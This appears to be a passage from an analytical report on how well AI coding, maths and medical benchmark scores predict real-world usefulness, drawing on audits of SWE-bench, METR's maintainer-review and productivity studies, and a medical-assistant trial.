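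A later study, *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), found a larger effect by having GPT-5 invent plausible but wrong patches and then write tests to catch them. The new tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of 11,041 patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified, all from the top 30 agents on its leaderboard. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which put it in fifth place, so even a buyer who used the leaderboard only to pick the best agent would also have been misled.

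Some of the new tests may be too strict. Yu and colleagues found 53 tasks for which GPT-5 had written tests that required details of the original fix, and they corrected those tests. Leaving out these tasks would lower the number of rejected patches to 1,683, or 15.2%. Their main example, an issue with how the web framework Django passes a database password to another program, is also debatable. The new test uses a password that isn't text, such as a number. Their summary of the issue doesn't mention such passwords, so OpenAI's reviewers might have called the test too wide.

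A grader's two kinds of error combine in a simple way. Let c be the share of tasks that an agent truly solves, r the chance that the grader rejects a correct patch, and f the chance that it accepts a wrong one. Then:

Score = c × (1 − r) + (1 − c) × f

Datacurve, a company with a rival benchmark, estimated that SWE-bench Pro's grader rejected 24% of correct patches and accepted 8.5% of wrong ones, VentureBeat reported. At those rates, an agent that actually solves 60% of the tasks would score 49%, and one that solves 10% would score 15%. Agents that solve less than about 26% of the tasks would score too high and those that solve more would score too low, which would narrow the gap between weak and strong agents.

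The rates are rough because they come from 30 tasks, a language model judged which patches were correct, and Datacurve had an interest in the result. They also can't be the same for every agent, because an r of 24% would cap every agent's score at 76%. An agent that remembers the original fix is less likely to fail over-strict tests, since the tests fit that fix. Contamination and bad tests can therefore reinforce each other, and OpenAI found signs of this on SWE-bench Verified.

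### Scores with an audit trail

Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes that every published leaderboard should include an audit trail. For each benchmark, the trail would document how people reviewed the tasks and what they removed, which unstated details the tests require, what the makers did to prevent leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. It would also include a separate score for any part of the benchmark that is cleaner than the rest.

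The separate score could distinguish agents that have the same overall score. Suppose two agents each pass 400 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, or 80%. The first passes 20 of the 82 tasks that OpenAI's reviewers found flawed and 380 of the other 418, or 91%. The second passes 60 of the flawed tasks, probably with help from memory, and only 340 of the others, or 81%.

Outsiders can't calculate this today, because OpenAI published the findings of its 2026 audits without saying which tasks failed. Ganhotra also wants the rule to cover companies' private benchmarks. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, it reported that the model scored 73.1% on an internal software engineering test, but didn't describe how it had built or checked the test. In the same announcement, OpenAI warned in a note to the SWE-bench Pro score that laboratories had seen evidence of memorisation, but this doesn't help readers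 correct the score.

Publishing the audit trail would take little work compared with running the audit, but the trail records only what reviewers noticed. In 2024, for example, OpenAI released its reviewers' labels for individual tasks, and three people had cleared each of the 82 tasks that later reviewers found flawed. Even a perfect trail would not show whether code that passes the tests is what a software project needs.

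### What maintainers would merge

In March 2026, METR published a study in which four maintainers of scikit-learn, the documentation tool Sphinx and the testing tool pytest reviewed 296 patches by AI agents for 95 of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. All the patches in the main analysis had passed the benchmark's tests. The models ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (both 2025). The maintainers decided whether they would merge each patch, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it.

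The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had merged, and said they would merge only 68% of them. METR treated the other 32% as a measure of how much maintainers' decisions vary and divided each model's result by 0.68. For example, if maintainers would merge a model's patches for 34% of the tasks, its adjusted score is 50%.

About half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged, even after adjusting for variation among maintainers. Judged by whether maintainers would merge their patches, the models scored on average 24 points lower than on the benchmark with this adjustment, and 35 points lower without it. The gap appeared in all three projects. Some of the rejected patches had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, which a programmer could tidy up. Others broke something else or failed to fix the problem.

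The size of the adjustment is less certain than METR's margins of error suggest, because METR calculated them as if the 68% were exact. With 47 patches, the true rate could be from about 55% to 81%. A model with a raw result of 34% would have an adjusted score between 42% and 62%. The gap would change in size but probably not disappear.

METR also converted the results into 50% time horizons. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was about 50 minutes when the benchmark's grader judged its work and about 8 minutes when maintainers did. These estimates require extrapolation, since SWE-bench tasks don't vary much in length. The maintainers' scores seemed to rise more slowly than the benchmark's, but the difference depended on which models METR included, so it is even less clear whether the gap was growing.

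The agents were at an important disadvantage because each had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer normally gets comments and revises the patch. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code, and it thinks better instructions might fix many of the problems. But METR also made the review more lenient by telling maintainers to ignore missing tests, although they would normally expect a patch to include tests. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is more than a year old.

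METR assumed that patches which failed the tests were bad, and checked this with a small sample. Maintainers reviewed 31 failed patches for 27 tasks and found only one task where the tests had rejected a patch worth merging. This result and OpenAI's audit can both be right, because a patch that fails an unfair test may also be wrong. OpenAI deliberately chose tasks that a strong model kept failing, and called a task flawed if its tests would reject some correct solutions. METR asked whether the particular patch that failed was good enough to merge.

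METR's sample is also too small to settle the matter, since one case in 27 is compatible with a true rate as high as 19%, and it wasn't random. As models improve, wrongly rejected patches should make up a larger share of their failures, because the models will learn to solve the other tasks but still fail the flawed ones. The assumption was therefore safer for the models METR tested than it would be for those of late 2026.

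Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) is a benchmark built on criteria that maintainers wrote for deciding whether code is fit to merge. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%. Each patch's score is a weighted average over the criteria, or zero if the patch fails an essential one, so 45.5% is not the share of Opus's patches that maintainers would merge. Opus led Gemini 4 Argon by 7 points on the previous version of the benchmark and leads it by 19 on this one, so two models that looked similar under one standard of usable code were far apart under a stricter one.

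Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) uses code licensed from private companies, which models are much less likely to have seen in training. Its tasks include billing customers correctly and calculating taxes. The best model, Claude Fable 5.1, solved 38.8%. The test has only ten tasks, so a different selection could easily have produced a very different figure. Cognition also sells a coding agent, so neither test is neutral. But both suggest that the gap METR measured has not closed with the newer models.

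### Whether programmers work faster

A patch that nobody would merge may still save a programmer time if it is a good start. METR tested whether AI saves developers time in a randomised trial between February and June 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers had expected it to make them faster.

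The result surprised many people, partly because the best models could already solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified by themselves. It is now mainly of historical interest. METR (2026) repeated the experiment from August 2025 with newer tools and a larger group that included ten of the original developers.

| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original study, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
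| Ten returning developers, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

A negative figure means that AI saved time. Neither of the newer results rules out a small slowdown, but METR considers both unreliable and probably too pessimistic. Many developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half of their tasks without AI. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. So the tasks where AI helped most were the most likely to be missing. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some people, and developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

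METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot from November, avoided the problem of missing tasks by giving all participants the same one. They had eight hours to speed up a program that trains a model, and METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

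This comparison is between two models, so it doesn't show how much faster either group was than people without AI. It also covers only one task, and the results of that task are unusually easy to check, since anyone can time a program to see whether it has improved. Still, it is direct evidence that a better model can make a person more productive, and the slowdown of early 2025 is a poor guide to what programmers can expect now.

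### When members of the public use the model

People who ask a chatbot about their symptoms are usually much less able to judge the answer than a programmer, who can read a patch and run it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026), Andrew Bean, who also led the review of 445 benchmarks, and colleagues tested whether such users benefit from a model's medical knowledge.

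Researchers gave 1,298 people in the UK written descriptions of medical situations and asked them what might be wrong and what to do about it, with choices ranging from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. They randomly assigned each person to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use any source. They also gave the same situations directly to the models.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
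|---|---|---|
| The models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The people who used a model did no better than the control group on either question. Much of the problem arose in the conversation, where participants often left out important symptoms and some did not adopt the model's correct suggestions. A worried person may not know which facts matter, so their question may lack details that most benchmark questions include.

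Tests that replaced the participants with simulated patients did not predict how real people would fare either. The three models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. The participants also only imagined being ill. The numbers will therefore change, but the design remains useful. An insurer could run the same comparison by testing a model on complete questions about its policies and then watching customers use the model.

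### Results on open problems in mathematics

The strongest case for benchmark scores comes from mathematics. FrontierMath's hardest tier has research-level problems, and the best model solved about 5% of them when Epoch AI launched the tier in July 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* A sceptic could have doubted this score for all the usual reasons, including Fodor's objection that the grader checks only the final answer.

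Within weeks, OpenAI's models were solving problems that had no known answer. In October, they proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) reports that a day later the company had a version of the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. The models could not have memorised the proof, because nobody had found it before, and its acceptance did not depend on a weak grader. In this field, rapidly rising scores were an accurate sign that models were becoming capable of original work.

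Benchmark scores were less informative about how often a model would succeed. On October 6, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in which an unreleased model solved or made progress on 372 problems. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports that the model had tried about 4,000, mostly with a single prompt each, which makes its success rate around 9%. This is close to the 10% that Khaitan and colleagues found for GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra on open conjectures in geometry. Open problems are much harder than benchmark questions, so a lower rate is unsurprising, but nobody could have worked out how much lower from the benchmark score of 97.6%.

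OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts the day after releasing them because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (2026). That is a very small share, but people could not have read them all in a day. About 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer could check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The rest depend on human readers to find any mistakes.

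### Where people can check the results

A success rate of 9% is excellent in mathematics and would be disastrous in customer service. The difference lies largely in what happens to the other 91%. If a reliable check removes the failures, they cost only computing time. If p is the chance that an attempt is right, and r and f are the checker's error rates as before, the share of accepted results that are right is:

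Right among accepted = p × (1 − r) / (p × (1 − r) + (1 − p) × f)

The table compares a perfect checker with one that has the error rates Datacurve estimated for SWE-bench Pro.

| Chance that an attempt is right | Right results with no check | With a perfect checker | With r = 24% and f = 8.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 9% | 100% | 47% |
| 50% | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| 90% | 90% | 100% | 99% |

With a perfect checker, a user can rely on every accepted result, however often the model fails. Calibration and stability then mainly affect how many attempts the user wastes. With the weaker checker, more than half of the accepted results from the 9% model are wrong. Software tests fall between these two checkers, because they catch many errors but, as the maintainers found, pass a lot of code that isn't ready to use.

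Other recent evidence fits the idea that benchmark gains carry over best to work that people can check. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 to be a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, but unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

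The pattern has at least two possible explanations. Users may get more from models on checkable work because they can discard the failures, or models may be better at such work because developers can train them on it with automatic rewards. If the first explanation is right, a company could get more out of existing models by building better checks, but if the second is right, it may have to wait for models trained on work like its own. The studies so far don't separate the two. Real tasks also differ from benchmark tasks in other ways, such as how much they depend on knowledge of the organisation that employees have but the instructions leave out.

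Even a perfect check covers only what someone has stated precisely. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the statement as written, but a person has to confirm that the statement is the one they meant. In Khaitan and colleagues' experiment, two of the conjectures as written were not the ones intended. An insurer reaches this limit much sooner. A program can recalculate the payment for a repair, but someone who knows the policy has to judge whether it covers the repair.
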